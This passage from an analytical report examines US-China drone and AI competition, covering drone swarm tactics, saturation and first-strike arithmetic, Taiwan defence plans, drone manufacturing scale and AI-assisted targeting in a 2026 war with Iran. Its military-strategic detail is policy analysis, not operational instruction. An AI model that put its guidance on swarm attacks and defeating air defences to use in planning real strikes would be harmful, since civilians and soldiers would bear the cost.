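Hegseth himself offers the strongest rival explanation, which is the war in Ukraine. When he announced the new command, he said the lesson there was "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that an army needs a system built to adapt. Drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in that war. On the more recent lesson from Iran, Benjamin Jensen, an analyst at a Washington think tank, told Task & Purpose that $100,000 drones had destroyed radars worth millions. Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* reports that defence officials also describe having to fire expensive interceptors at cheap drones as a "math problem".

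Some of the spending has little to do with China. Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary, chose defence against small drones as Replicator's second project. He had seen what roadside bombs did to American troops in Iraq and feared that drones from Iran and the groups it backs would do the same. The military command responsible for Latin America wants drones for use against drug traffickers. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among the threats that justify the budget, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea.

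Still, the war in Ukraine and concern about China are hard to separate as reasons for the Pentagon's drone plans. Ukraine used cheap drones to hold off a larger army, and Hicks wanted to use them the same way against the PLA. The war better explains why the Pentagon chose small drones than why it wanted thousands of them in the Pacific.

Plans for a war over Taiwan are another reason. The Belfer study cites wargames in which the United States could lose dozens of ships and use up its long-range munitions within the first week. Those results would give the American military a reason to want weapons it could replace quickly, even if China had no drones. China would want drones for a blockade or an invasion. Both would be preparing for a particular war rather than responding to the other's latest weapon.

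Cheap weapons also appeal to any military whose ships and aircraft keep getting more expensive. One of Replicator's aims was to make China spend more on shooting down each drone than the drone cost. Hegseth now wants a mix of expensive and cheap weapons because, he says, "we need both quality and quantity".

Companies benefit from the competition, and some have a say in it. Anduril makes the Fury and sold several other systems to Replicator. DAWG plans to spread out its spending partly to keep production lines active. Luckey will also help lead Project Meridian, a Pentagon study that is supposed to identify gaps in American capabilities, with a report due in January 2027, according to MeriTalk. He will be helping to define needs that his own company could be paid to meet, though none of this proves that a company caused the Pentagon to buy something it didn't need. China's government has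 used financial incentives to draw private companies into the same work, so firms there also have an interest in the competition continuing.

Domestic politics affects the timing and size of programmes more than their direction. Hicks used the threat from China to push through changes that reformers had wanted for years. Senator Roger Wicker, a Republican, then called for spending on Replicator to rise to $5 billion a year. In 2026, Senate appropriators objected to Trump's use of one-time funding, but they wanted to spend more on drones than his regular budget proposed. Because both parties accept that China is a threat, the claim is useful to anyone in Washington who needs money, which is a reason to be a little sceptical when officials make it.

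### Falling behind or being struck first?

A country that fears falling behind will buy whatever its rival has, or something better, while one that fears being struck first will pay for forces that can survive an attack, even if they don't otherwise make it stronger.

Most of what American officials have published about AI and drones expresses the first fear. According to DefenseScoop, Hegseth complained that the United States was holding a "peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries were "running a wartime arms race". The Pentagon's reaction to the parade expressed the same fear, as did the Chinese white paper's warning about a technological gap. The white paper described being surprised by a new technology, not by an attack.

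Fear of being struck first appears in the case for Replicator. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon wanted to spread its combat power over many cheap systems so that an enemy would find it harder to "target and neutralize" them. This dispersal should make waiting less dangerous for the United States. But it was only one of the programme's aims, and many cheap drones would be as useful late in a war as at the start.

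Spending that doesn't involve AI is better evidence of the fear. In *Concrete Sky* (2025), Thomas Shugart and Timothy Walton used satellite images to count aircraft shelters. Since the early 2010s, China had more than doubled its hardened shelters, to over 800. The United States had added two within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait, not counting those at its bases in South Korea. China seems to have feared an attack on its airfields enough to spend heavily on shelters. The US Air Force has put more effort into exercises that disperse its aircraft among small airfields.

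The public record is incomplete, especially on the Chinese side. War plans are secret, and a government may not want to reveal how badly a surprise attack would hurt it. The Pentagon has less reason to hide such a weakness, since admitting it to Congress can help get money to fix it. Even so, the Pentagon publicly justifies its drones mostly by citing the size of China's forces and how fast they are improving.

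## Do drone swarms reward whoever attacks first?

Whether drone swarms reward the side that attacks first depends mostly on how far the drones can fly and where their owner keeps them. Short-range drones hidden around Taiwan would work almost as well after a Chinese attack as before it, so they reduce the pressure to strike first. Long-range drones parked at a few large bases increase that pressure. Few of the drones that either country has shown operate as true swarms, but large numbers of cheap drones raise most of the same problems.

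### How a swarm works

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) distinguishes a swarm, in which drones exchange information and change their behaviour as a group, from a large salvo of drones flying programmed routes.

To do this, the drones have to share what they see. One drone's camera may show a vehicle half hidden by trees while another sees it from the side. Software that combines the two views can better tell a real launcher from a decoy and locate it.

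Drones in a swarm also have to divide up the targets. The simplest methods need hardly any communication. In a salvo of British Brimstone missiles, which entered service more than 20 years ago, the first missile attacks the most important target, the second attacks the next, and so on. Russia's V2U drones have wings of different colours, so each drone can watch the one ahead of it in the queue and take over if it misses. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go before its turn and take the drones behind it along, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*.

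More advanced drones reassign targets by radio. Each carries its own copy of the software, so the attack doesn't depend on a single lead drone. If the enemy shoots down five drones, the others can close the gap and divide up the targets those five were assigned. Drones flown separately can't do this unless their pilots talk to each other. They also need far more people, since even a small drone can require up to six people to fly and maintain it.

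CETC, a Chinese state-owned company that builds swarms, says that groups of identical drones can already do all this. But Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reported that the company also says swarms still have trouble combining aircraft with boats and ground vehicles, spotting small targets against a cluttered background and inventing new tactics when the enemy adapts. CETC also complained of duplicated projects and hype in its own industry. A company that sells swarms has little reason to invent such weaknesses, so these admissions are more believable than its claims about what swarms can already do.

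### What the two countries have shown

In March 2026, Chinese state television showed a CETC drone swarm system called Atlas. Each launch truck carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, so it could launch them all in under two and a half minutes. One operator can control 96 drones, according to Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026). In the test, the drones picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* points out that all the information about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts with ties to the state.

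A larger number of drones can be weaker evidence of how a swarm would perform in combat. In November 2026, 3,000 drones flew in a light show over Changchun for the air force's anniversary, according to China Military Online's *3,000 drones light up night sky to mark 77th anniversary of PLA* (2026). Nobody tries to jam or shoot down the drones in a light show.

The United States has tested how many drones one person can supervise. In a 2021 exercise in Tennessee, a single operator oversaw more than 100 cheap air and ground drones. In a later exercise, a soldier with 20 minutes of training managed 45 drones for two and a half hours, according to Bajak's *Competition to field military drone swarms could fuel global arms race* (2024). Tests with live warheads have been much smaller. In a video that the Pentagon released in early 2026, one soldier oversaw three drones as they struck three targets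 at once, according to Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026). American forces have since used one-way attack drones, which crash into their targets, against Iran, but such drones don't necessarily operate as a swarm.

Neither country has shown a large swarm in combat. In 2025, the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute judged that the PLA had not "fully realized" its swarm tactics, but that they were more likely to appear in a near-term conflict than its methods for teaming drones with crewed aircraft (The Washington Times, 2025).

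### What has worked in combat

Israel used a swarm in Gaza in 2021 to look for rocket crews, though it's unclear how the drones communicated. Most of the other evidence comes from Ukraine, and it involves small groups. The Ukrainian-American company Swarmer says its software has been in combat since April 2024. One of its groups consisted of a scout and two bombers under a single operator, and it has tested groups of up to 25. The operator chooses the targets. Swarmer's US chief executive told AFP that the technology can't yet be trusted to decide what a valid target is, according to The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*

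A Ukrainian system called Pasika lets drones fly to an area and circle there on their own until the operator assigns targets. A soldier who uses it told The Straits Times that it had stopped massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for drones flown one at a time. Another battalion uses group control to carry supplies and doubled its deliveries within a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). Its operators still take over each drone for the last few minutes.

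Russia launches hundreds of drones at once but with little coordination. It mixes armed drones with decoys and varies their routes and altitudes to confuse Ukraine's air defences. Militarnyi found no public evidence that these drones divide targets among themselves in flight. Ukraine's drones are better coordinated but launched in smaller numbers, and neither country has yet combined that coordination with numbers on Russia's scale.

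### The arithmetic of saturation

The number of drones matters even if they don't coordinate, because a defender can run out of interceptors. Suppose an air base has 80 interceptors, each with a 90 percent chance of stopping one drone. If 100 drones attack, the base stops 72 on average and 28 get through. If 200 attack, it still stops only 72, and 128 get through. Doubling the size of the attack more than quadruples the number of drones that get through, because the base has nothing left to fire after the first 80.

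Real drones break down or miss, and ships can shoot at them with guns as well as missiles. In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) calculated that a single raid by 100 attack drones would hit only two or three ships in a Chinese invasion fleet. Adding 50 cruise missiles would raise this to about ten, partly because the fleet would still be dealing with one kind of weapon when the other arrived. China has more than 140 major surface warships, so Taiwan would need many such raids.

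Prices seem to favour the attacker. cUAS Hub's *Think Tank Warns US Is Unprepared for Mass Drone Threats* reports that American forces have fired interceptors costing millions of dollars at drones worth about $50,000. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told Congress during the war with Iran that there are "finite limits to the magazine", or stock of munitions, according to The Tribune's *US commander highlights the threat China poses*.

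Cheaper defences could reverse this. Ukraine has brought down thousands of Russian attack drones with the Surveyor, a fast interceptor drone that costs about $15,000. Suppose the air base adds 384 of these, and each has an even chance of stopping a drone. The base can send three after each of the 128 drones that got past its missiles, so only 16 reach their targets. The extra interceptors cost about $5.8 million. To get 128 drones through again, the attacker would need roughly 170 more, which would cost about $8.5 million at $50,000 each. By Jervis's test, defence would then be cheaper than attack, and a race between the two should slow.

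The result depends on the interceptors being close enough to reach the drones in time, and on the three attempts not failing for the same reason, such as fog. Microwave weapons could change the result more, because one weapon can disable many drones without using up missiles. China is developing one, the Hurricane 3000. *Countering the Swarm* (CNAS, 2025) found the US military unprepared for mass drone attacks. The Pentagon has since sent more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to the Middle East and plans to supply its Pacific forces too, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026).

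### Losing drones on the ground

Suppose two rivals each have 200 drones and 80 interceptors. A country that attacks first gets 128 drones through. If it waits and the enemy destroys half its drones on the ground, it can launch only 100 and gets 28 through. Losing half its drones reduces the number that get through by more than three-quarters, because the lost drones would have arrived after the enemy's interceptors had run out.

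| Situation | Hits if it attacks first | Hits if the enemy attacks first | First-strike advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would lose half its drones on the ground | 128 | 28 | 100 |
| It disperses them and would lose only a tenth | 128 | 108 | 20 |
| It would lose half, but the enemy has added 384 cheap interceptors | 16 | about 0 | 16 |

Dispersal and cheap interceptors both remove most of the advantage of striking first. Dispersal leaves the country attacked first able to hit back hard, while cheap interceptors weaken both the first strike and the retaliation. The example leaves out everything else a first strike might destroy, including interceptors, radars and crewed aircraft.

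### Hellscape and the case for the defender

In 2024, Paparo said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. He hoped to make Chinese forces "utterly miserable for a month" while other American forces got into position, as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger*.

Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that Hellscape would work better as a plan for Taiwan's own forces. Between 80 and 40 kilometres from the coast, long-range aerial, surface and underwater drones would attack any Chinese ship they found. Closer in, mines would slow the landing craft while groups of 15 to 20 drones attacked them from several directions. Over the last 5 kilometres and on the beaches, Taiwanese soldiers could see their targets and use small, cheap drones.

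The plan assumes that China strikes first. Taiwan's troops would hide, spread out and wait for the fleet rather than try to stop the opening missile barrage, which would soon overwhelm the island's defences. A pickup truck carrying drones looks like any other truck, while landing craft have to cross open water to one of a few suitable beaches. Even without sinking a ship, the drones could keep it out of action for days by damaging its electronics, and China would need most of its transports to make the crossing several times.

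Taiwan may not be able to do this. It makes far fewer drones than the plan requires, and its military still prefers fighter jets and submarines. Modern War Institute's *Hellscape Defense in Taiwan* argues that Taiwan's armed forces are unlikely to modernise their equipment and doctrine enough. China could also choose a blockade, which would let its ships stay further out, beyond the range of most of the drones.

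### The case for the attacker

China could use similar drones to clear the way for an invasion. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) studied Chinese military writing from 2020 to 2024. It found that specialists expected drones to replace some crewed aircraft and ships, and that they discussed using drones in a landing on Taiwan or a blockade. Paparo told senators in April 2026 that China wants a drone force to lead an assault, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. The Chinese military commentator Wang Yunfei has said that one use for Atlas is to saturate enemy air defences.

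Such attacks would be dangerous for Hellscape, which relies on mobile missile launchers to keep Chinese aircraft from hunting Taiwan's drone crews. If the launchers fire at cheap drones, they use up missiles and reveal where they are. If they stay hidden, Chinese aircraft can search more freely. Taiwan would need cheap interceptors to shoot down the drones so it could save its missiles for the aircraft.

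Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb is the best evidence of what cheap drones can do in a surprise attack. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from hiding places inside Russia and struck bombers at their bases, thousands of kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. The drones did not coordinate as a swarm. Militarnyi attributes the success to 18 months of planning and deception, and cautions that one exceptional raid doesn't give a country a lasting ability to repeat it. But air forces everywhere park expensive aircraft in the open, and other countries could copy the method.

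The war in Ukraine therefore supports both sides of the argument. Drones over the front line have inflicted heavy losses on whichever army tries to advance, but drones have also destroyed aircraft parked on runways. In both cases, they helped the hidden side against the exposed one. The attacker would be exposed during a landing on Taiwan, while aircraft parked in Japan and Guam would be exposed in the first hours of a war.

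Pettyjohn found in *Evolution Not Revolution*, a companion report to CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), that drones in Ukraine had so far improved existing ways of fighting rather than revolutionised them. This is a reason for caution about large claims that drones favour either the attacker or the defender. Paparo thinks cheap weapons can favour the defender, but only if they are numerous, keep coming and are directed with AI's help.

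### Distance, jamming and weather

Unless American troops were already on Taiwan, their drones would have to come from ships or distant bases. They would need more range than Taiwan's own drones, so they would cost more and there would be fewer of them. *Swarms over the Strait* recommended a mix of "good enough" long-range drones and a smaller number of stealthy ones, according to the Taipei Times (2024). In a November 2025 wargame, the Atlantic Council tested underwater drones with ranges of over 1,000 kilometres and found that they would be useful but not decisive, and vulnerable in the shallow waters of the Taiwan Strait.

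Jamming causes many of the drone losses in Ukraine. It can cut a drone off from its operator and from satellite navigation. If it also blocks the radio links between drones, they can no longer act as a swarm. Ukrainian companies have developed "pixel lock", in which the operator picks a target on the screen and the drone keeps flying towards it after losing contact. China's military claimed in 2023 that dozens of drones had lost contact because of jamming, regrouped and completed their attack unaided.

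The country that starts a war chooses when the jamming begins. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect a Chinese invasion to open with attacks on Taiwan's satellite links and networks. Drones that depend on those links would be most useful before the attack, which gives their owner a reason to use them early. The owner could wait if the drones were able to finish a mission without the links, because they would still work after the attack.

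Weather also helps the side that chooses the day, since strong winds and rough seas hamper small drones and drone boats. But an invasion by sea, unlike a raid on an airfield, needs calm water for its landing craft, and calm weather also suits the defender's drones.

### Range, basing and dispersal

A drone that flies 5 kilometres can defend a beach on Taiwan but can't threaten the Chinese mainland. Pettyjohn and Campbell want the attack drones in the outer part of Hellscape to have a range of at least 300 kilometres, so that crews could launch them from many parts of the island and China would struggle to find them. That range would help Taiwan's drones survive a first strike, but it would also put Chinese ports within reach, which would let Taiwan strike first.

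Dispersal has a similar drawback. Atlas trucks spread along China's coast would be hard to destroy, so China would have less reason to use them early, but they could also attack with very little warning. On balance, dispersal probably makes a crisis safer if the other side has protected its own aircraft and radars, because a surprise attack would then gain little. American air bases near Taiwan don't meet that condition, since the United States has built hardly any new aircraft shelters there. Building more shelters might reduce the temptation to strike first as much as adding more drones would.

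Whether drone swarms reward attacking first may depend mostly on where the United States stores its drones before a crisis. Chinese officials mocked Hellscape in public, but *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026) found that many Chinese military experts take it seriously. They suggest countering it with lasers on ships, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines. Attacking supply lines would do little against drones already hidden on Taiwan. But if the drones were still in American warehouses when a crisis began, shipping them to the island would give China a reason to attack before they arrived.

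## How far can weapons production run without people?

Weapons production still depends on people at almost every stage. Workers assemble combat drones by hand at the best-known new American plant, and Ukraine's output of millions of drones a year started in small workshops. Some researchers expect AI and robots to take over all of this work, after which output could double at least once a year. Full automation would require more capable AI than anyone has built.

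### Why output affects the fear of a first strike

A country that can replace its losses quickly has less to fear from a surprise attack. If a raid destroys 5,000 of its drones, replacing them takes ten months at 500 a month but about two weeks at 10,000 a month. In Ellsberg's terms, higher output raises S, the value to the country of a war in which the enemy strikes first, so waiting in a crisis is less risky.

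The same factories can give a rival a motive for a preventive strike. If one country's production is growing much faster than the other's, the slower country has a better chance of winning a war this year than next year. The Indian Express reports that operatives from the United States, China and Russia already watch one another's factory lines for clues.

Factories are also worth attacking early. If a plant makes 10,000 drones a month, destroying it on the first day of a year-long war prevents 120,000 drones, while destroying it after ten months prevents only 20,000. Ferguson's *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) includes drone factories among the targets that a better-equipped American military could have covered with drones in Iran. Attacking factories in China would mean bombing the mainland of a nuclear power, which is a strong reason for restraint.

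Production matters less in a short war. If China could take Taiwan before American forces arrived in strength, the drones already in the region would matter far more than those that factories in Ohio had yet to build. Output matters most in a war that lasts for months, and in the years before a war, when each government compares the other's factories with its own.

### Anduril's plant in Ohio

When Anduril began making the Fury at Arsenal-1, its Ohio plant, in March 2026, about 30 workers were building the aircraft at 22 workstations. John Malone, who runs production, said the plant was "definitely automation-free to start", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026).

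Workers first assemble the structure, then install the hydraulics, fuel lines and electronics. They add the landing gear, wings and engine, and test the systems at the last few stations. With one shift, an aircraft spends about five working days at each station, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of ‘Fury’ Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory*. Once full, the line would produce about 50 aircraft a year, which is Anduril's initial goal.

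Anduril showed its first finished Ohio-built Fury drone on 27 July 2026. Malone said three shifts could build up to 12 a month, according to WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026). By 2035, the company wants the whole site to make tens of thousands of weapons a year with about 4,000 employees, according to Dayton Daily News' *Anduril, one year later*. If the site made 20,000 weapons a year, it would still need one employee for every five weapons.

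Anduril has a practical reason to start without robots. One of its executives told Breaking Defense that Tesla had endangered the launch of its Model 3 car by trying to automate everything, and had ended up building cars in a tent. Malone said that a huge robot for installing wings would make the production line very hard to change. He would rather watch people do the work first and then consider robots for painting, assembling smaller sections and moving aircraft between stations. Arsenal-1 therefore shows how one company opens a factory quickly, but it is little guide to how automated the factory could be in ten years.

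The more automated American projects are still plans or trials. Anduril intends to build a $3.7 billion "highly automated" plant for submarine parts, according to American Machinist's *Anduril's Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program* (2026). The robotics company Machina has a $9 million contract to prove that its robots can build LUCAS attack drones at remote sites, in factories that fit into containers, according to Altman's *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (2026). Several small factories would be harder to destroy than one big one, but they would all need deliveries of parts.

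### What the United States has bought

The Pentagon buys small attack drones in bulk through Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion programme in which companies compete for increasingly large orders. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera until they hit the target and explode. The original plan was to buy about 340,000 drones over two years while the price fell from $5,000 to $2,300 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. By autumn 2026, the goal had fallen to about 250,000 drones by the end of 2027, according to AviationPros' *US Starts at ‘Basically Zero’ in Building Cheap Military Drones*. The Pentagon now hopes to pay about $3,000 each.

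Deliveries have been late. More than five months after the first competition, the programme's public tracker showed that companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order, and only three of the 11 had finished. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, thinks the likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from outside China. American law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese parts.

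In September, the Pentagon went ahead with a second round, for 60,000 drones. That month, the Army said it was close to having enough small attack drones for every squad but still had to train soldiers to fly them, according to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* (2026). Even a fully automated factory would not remove the need for this training unless the drones could fly themselves.

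### How Ukraine made five million drones

Ukraine made nearly five million drones in 2025, or about 400,000 a month, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, expected Ukraine to make six to seven million FPV attack drones in 2026. He said his programme would have ordered just under 200,000 in total by February 2027, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026). At six million a year, Ukraine would make that many in about 12 days. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has given a higher figure of ten million for 2026, perhaps because he was counting other kinds of drone too.

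Ukraine did not need robots to scale up drone production. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, describes how the country's production of first-person-view (FPV) drones began in artisan workshops rather than traditional factories and grew to more than two million a year. Workshops are harder for an enemy to find than a large plant.

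Roblin notes, however, that Ukraine and Russia both rely on cheap Chinese parts to build drones by the million. The United States could not copy this method in a war against China, because it would depend on its enemy for the parts.

### China's advantage in parts and robots

China is the dominant supplier of drone batteries, motors and propellers. It also makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets in drone motors, according to Vision of Humanity, and has tightened export controls on rare earth minerals since 2025. American drone makers have looked for other suppliers, but a part from Japan or Texas may contain Chinese components. Adam Bry, head of the American drone maker Skydio, told AviationPros that anyone who claims zero dependence on China "is probably deluding themselves".

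The US government is making the shortage worse for now in the hope of ending it later. In July 2026, the Pentagon tightened its rules on American-made parts, and in August, President Trump imposed tariffs of up to 100 percent on imported drones and components. New suppliers are starting small. Two American companies plan to assemble 210,000 drone battery packs between 2027 and 2029, according to Shephard's *Global Ordnance and Sparkz disclose plans for 500,000 US-made UAV batteries*. At one pack per drone, that would be too few for the drones the Pentagon wants to buy by the end of 2027.

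China also has many more robots than the United States. Its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, about nine times as many as American factories. In 2025, Chinese companies sold close to 90 percent of the world's humanoid robots. China also has "dark factories", such as Xiaomi's phone plant in Beijing, where so few people work that the lights can stay off.

These figures cover the whole economy, so they don't measure how automated China's weapons factories are. Much of the world's demand for robotic arms comes from makers of cars and electronics. A phone plant can make one design for months, while drones in Ukraine may need new software or components within weeks. Such frequent changes favour human workers who can learn a new task in an afternoon.

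Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that China could quickly raise its output to 500,000 small drones a month. That estimate may be too low, since Ukraine already makes about that many and depends on Chinese parts. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026. Many of those will be for civilians, but the same companies could make military drones in a war.

### Jobs that robots can't yet do

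Beyond assembly, people redesign drones when the enemy learns to jam them, find new suppliers when parts run out, and decide whether a batch is good enough to use. In August 2026, the Pentagon's tracker still listed every drone delivered by three of the Drone Dominance companies as "pending inspection". Anduril does no flight testing and uses no explosives in Ohio, so people elsewhere have to do that work.

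Industrial robots are fast and precise when each part is in the expected place. They have much more trouble with loose cables, bent parts and unfamiliar rooms. Vision of Humanity cites a finding by Stanford researchers that AI-powered robots still fail at nine in ten everyday tasks. Factories are more orderly than homes, so robots would probably do better on an assembly line. The failure rate is a better guide to repairs and construction, which a factory also needs.

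### The argument for an industrial explosion

Some researchers think that AI will eventually do all of these jobs and that production would then speed up dramatically, which they call an industrial explosion. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues this in detail in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). His argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. He accepts that current systems are not close to this.

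He argues that AGI could control robots, because many jobs done at a computer already require spatial reasoning and quick reactions. The robots would be fairly cheap, since they use the same kinds of parts as cars. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

A shortage of workers now limits how many factories are worth building, because an extra factory is useless without staff. If factories could make robots that did their workers' jobs, most of their output could go into more factories, power plants and robots. The speed of growth would then depend on how long this machinery took to make a complete copy of itself.

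Binder estimated how quickly a fully automated economy could double its output, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into making aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into making aircraft. He found that with 2017 production methods, output could double about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. If people consumed half the output instead of reinvesting it, doubling would take 20 months.

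Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, discuss a case for much faster growth, with output doubling every week, in *When will AI transform the physical world?* They describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without them, and finally machines build things with atomic precision, a technology that does not yet exist in any general form. They also ask whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one, which is relevant to China because it already has so many factories.

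### What could slow it down

*Materials* are unlikely to stop the growth in the long run. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output in Binder's model, so even a large rise in its costs would have little effect. But a parts shortage delays American drones today because the United States lacks plants that turn minerals into magnets and magnets into motors, not because ore is scarce. Those plants will take years to build.

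Energy is a more serious limit. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double even after AGI arrives, and another two years to double again. A government could give weapons factories priority, but it would have to take the power from other users.

*Machine tools*, which cut and shape metal parts, are also scarce, and so are the precision gears in robots' joints. Denain and Rivière calculate that the current supply of gears would limit world production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025. They expect the supply to grow if demand does. Drones don't need these gears, so drone production could surge long before there were enough robots to do people's work.

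*Testing* takes just as long when assembly speeds up. An undetected design fault could leave an army with 100,000 useless drones. AI could run more tests in simulation, but engineers would still want to see the drone fly through real jamming.

Permitting and construction differ greatly between the two countries. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies could build a robot factory in six to nine months in China if money were no object, but would need two years or more in most Western countries. Binder doubts that regulation would stop an industrial explosion, because a country that held back would soon face a rival with a much larger industrial base. That argument would appeal to governments that already believe they are in a race.

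A few jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could help with it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This argument is weaker if the remaining tasks require years of experience with explosives or precision machinery, because the freed workers could not learn them easily.

### Two years of doubling

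Suppose a country makes 10,000 drones a month. The table shows its monthly output after one and two years at different growth rates.

| Output doubles every | After one year | After two years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 months | 12,900 | 16,600 | World drone production, 2022–2025 (Denain and Rivière) |
| 12 months | 20,000 | 40,000 | A fully automated economy (Binder) |
| 8 months | 28,000 | 80,000 | American fighter planes in the Second World War, calculated from Denain and Rivière |
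| 3 months | 160,000 | 2,560,000 | Hypothetical |

The wartime figure shows that one industry can double in less than a year without AI if a government gives it enough money, workers and factories. Drone production is a small part of the economy, so it could grow faster than the whole economy until it ran short of parts or power.

Doubling every three months for two years would be much harder. At $3,000 each, the drones made in the final month would cost $7.7 billion, and if each had four propellers, they would need more than ten million motors. Output would also have to grow four- to eightfold in the six to nine months it takes to build a factory in China, so the country would have to keep starting new factories with several times its existing capacity, long before it needed them. Existing car factories and workshops could help at first, but not for the full two years.

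The growth rate matters for preventive war because it determines how much less a country produces when it is behind its rival. If output doubles every year, a country that is six months behind makes about 71 percent as many drones as its rival. If output doubles every three months, it makes only 25 percent as many. Leaders who expected the second case might think they had to act within months. This fear is also relevant to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which both countries rapidly build up robot economies.

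A few months of rapid growth would not show which path a country was on, because output at any new factory rises quickly until it reaches capacity. The evidence would be more convincing if output kept doubling after the first plants reached capacity, and if production of motors, batteries, machine tools and electricity grew to match. Satellite images could show new buildings and power lines, but a rival would have trouble judging how many people worked inside without spies or inspectors there.

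The number of workers is probably the most useful figure. If production were moving toward full automation, output would rise much faster than employment, and robots would make a growing share of the machinery for the next factory. Arsenal-1 is still growing by hiring. It had about 50 workers in January 2026 and more than 300 in October, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026).

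## What happens when strike decisions run at machine speed?

AI lets armed forces hit many more targets in the first hours of a war, which increases the advantage of attacking first. It also leaves people less time to catch mistakes. Both effects appeared in the American war with Iran in 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in a day, including a girls' school. That spring, a chatbot's error nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship.

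### Where AI shortens the kill chain

American doctrine divides the kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Finding* means noticing something that might be worth attacking, such as a missile launcher in a satellite image. The Maven Smart System, the software that Palantir developed under Project Maven, draws a yellow box around possible targets so that analysts only have to check them, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

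To *fix* and *track* a target, analysts work out exactly where it is and follow it if it moves. Maven helps by putting radar, intercepted signals and video on one map. US forces in the Middle East were feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

In the *target* step, commanders decide whether to attack and with what. Maven ranks the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and an officer can send the order from the same screen. Anthropic's language model Claude, which Palantir built into Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

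AI saves the least time when forces *engage*, because a cruise missile takes more than an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres, however quickly commanders order the launch. An autonomous weapon could save time at this step by attacking without waiting for approval. Finally, analysts *assess* the damage. Maven can review their reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

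In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the war with Iran as head of US Central Command, said AI could do work in seconds that once took hours or days. He also said humans would always make the final decision to shoot, according to RTÉ.

### A thousand targets in a day

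The war began on 28 February 2026 with a joint American and Israeli attack. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Lopez, 2026, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*). The number for the first 12 hours is less certain. An unnamed US official reported almost 900 strikes. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) attributed them to American and Israeli forces together, while TWZ, a military news site, attributed them to US forces alone.

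These two figures can't show whether the pace slowed during the day, because one counts strikes and the other counts targets. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, explains in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) that a target may take several strikes and a strike may drop several bombs. It estimated that the two countries together hit about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours, while the American-led coalition against the Islamic State had needed six months to hit 3,000. The first day was not a record, however, since Israel said it hit 1,600 targets in Lebanon on one day in September 2024.

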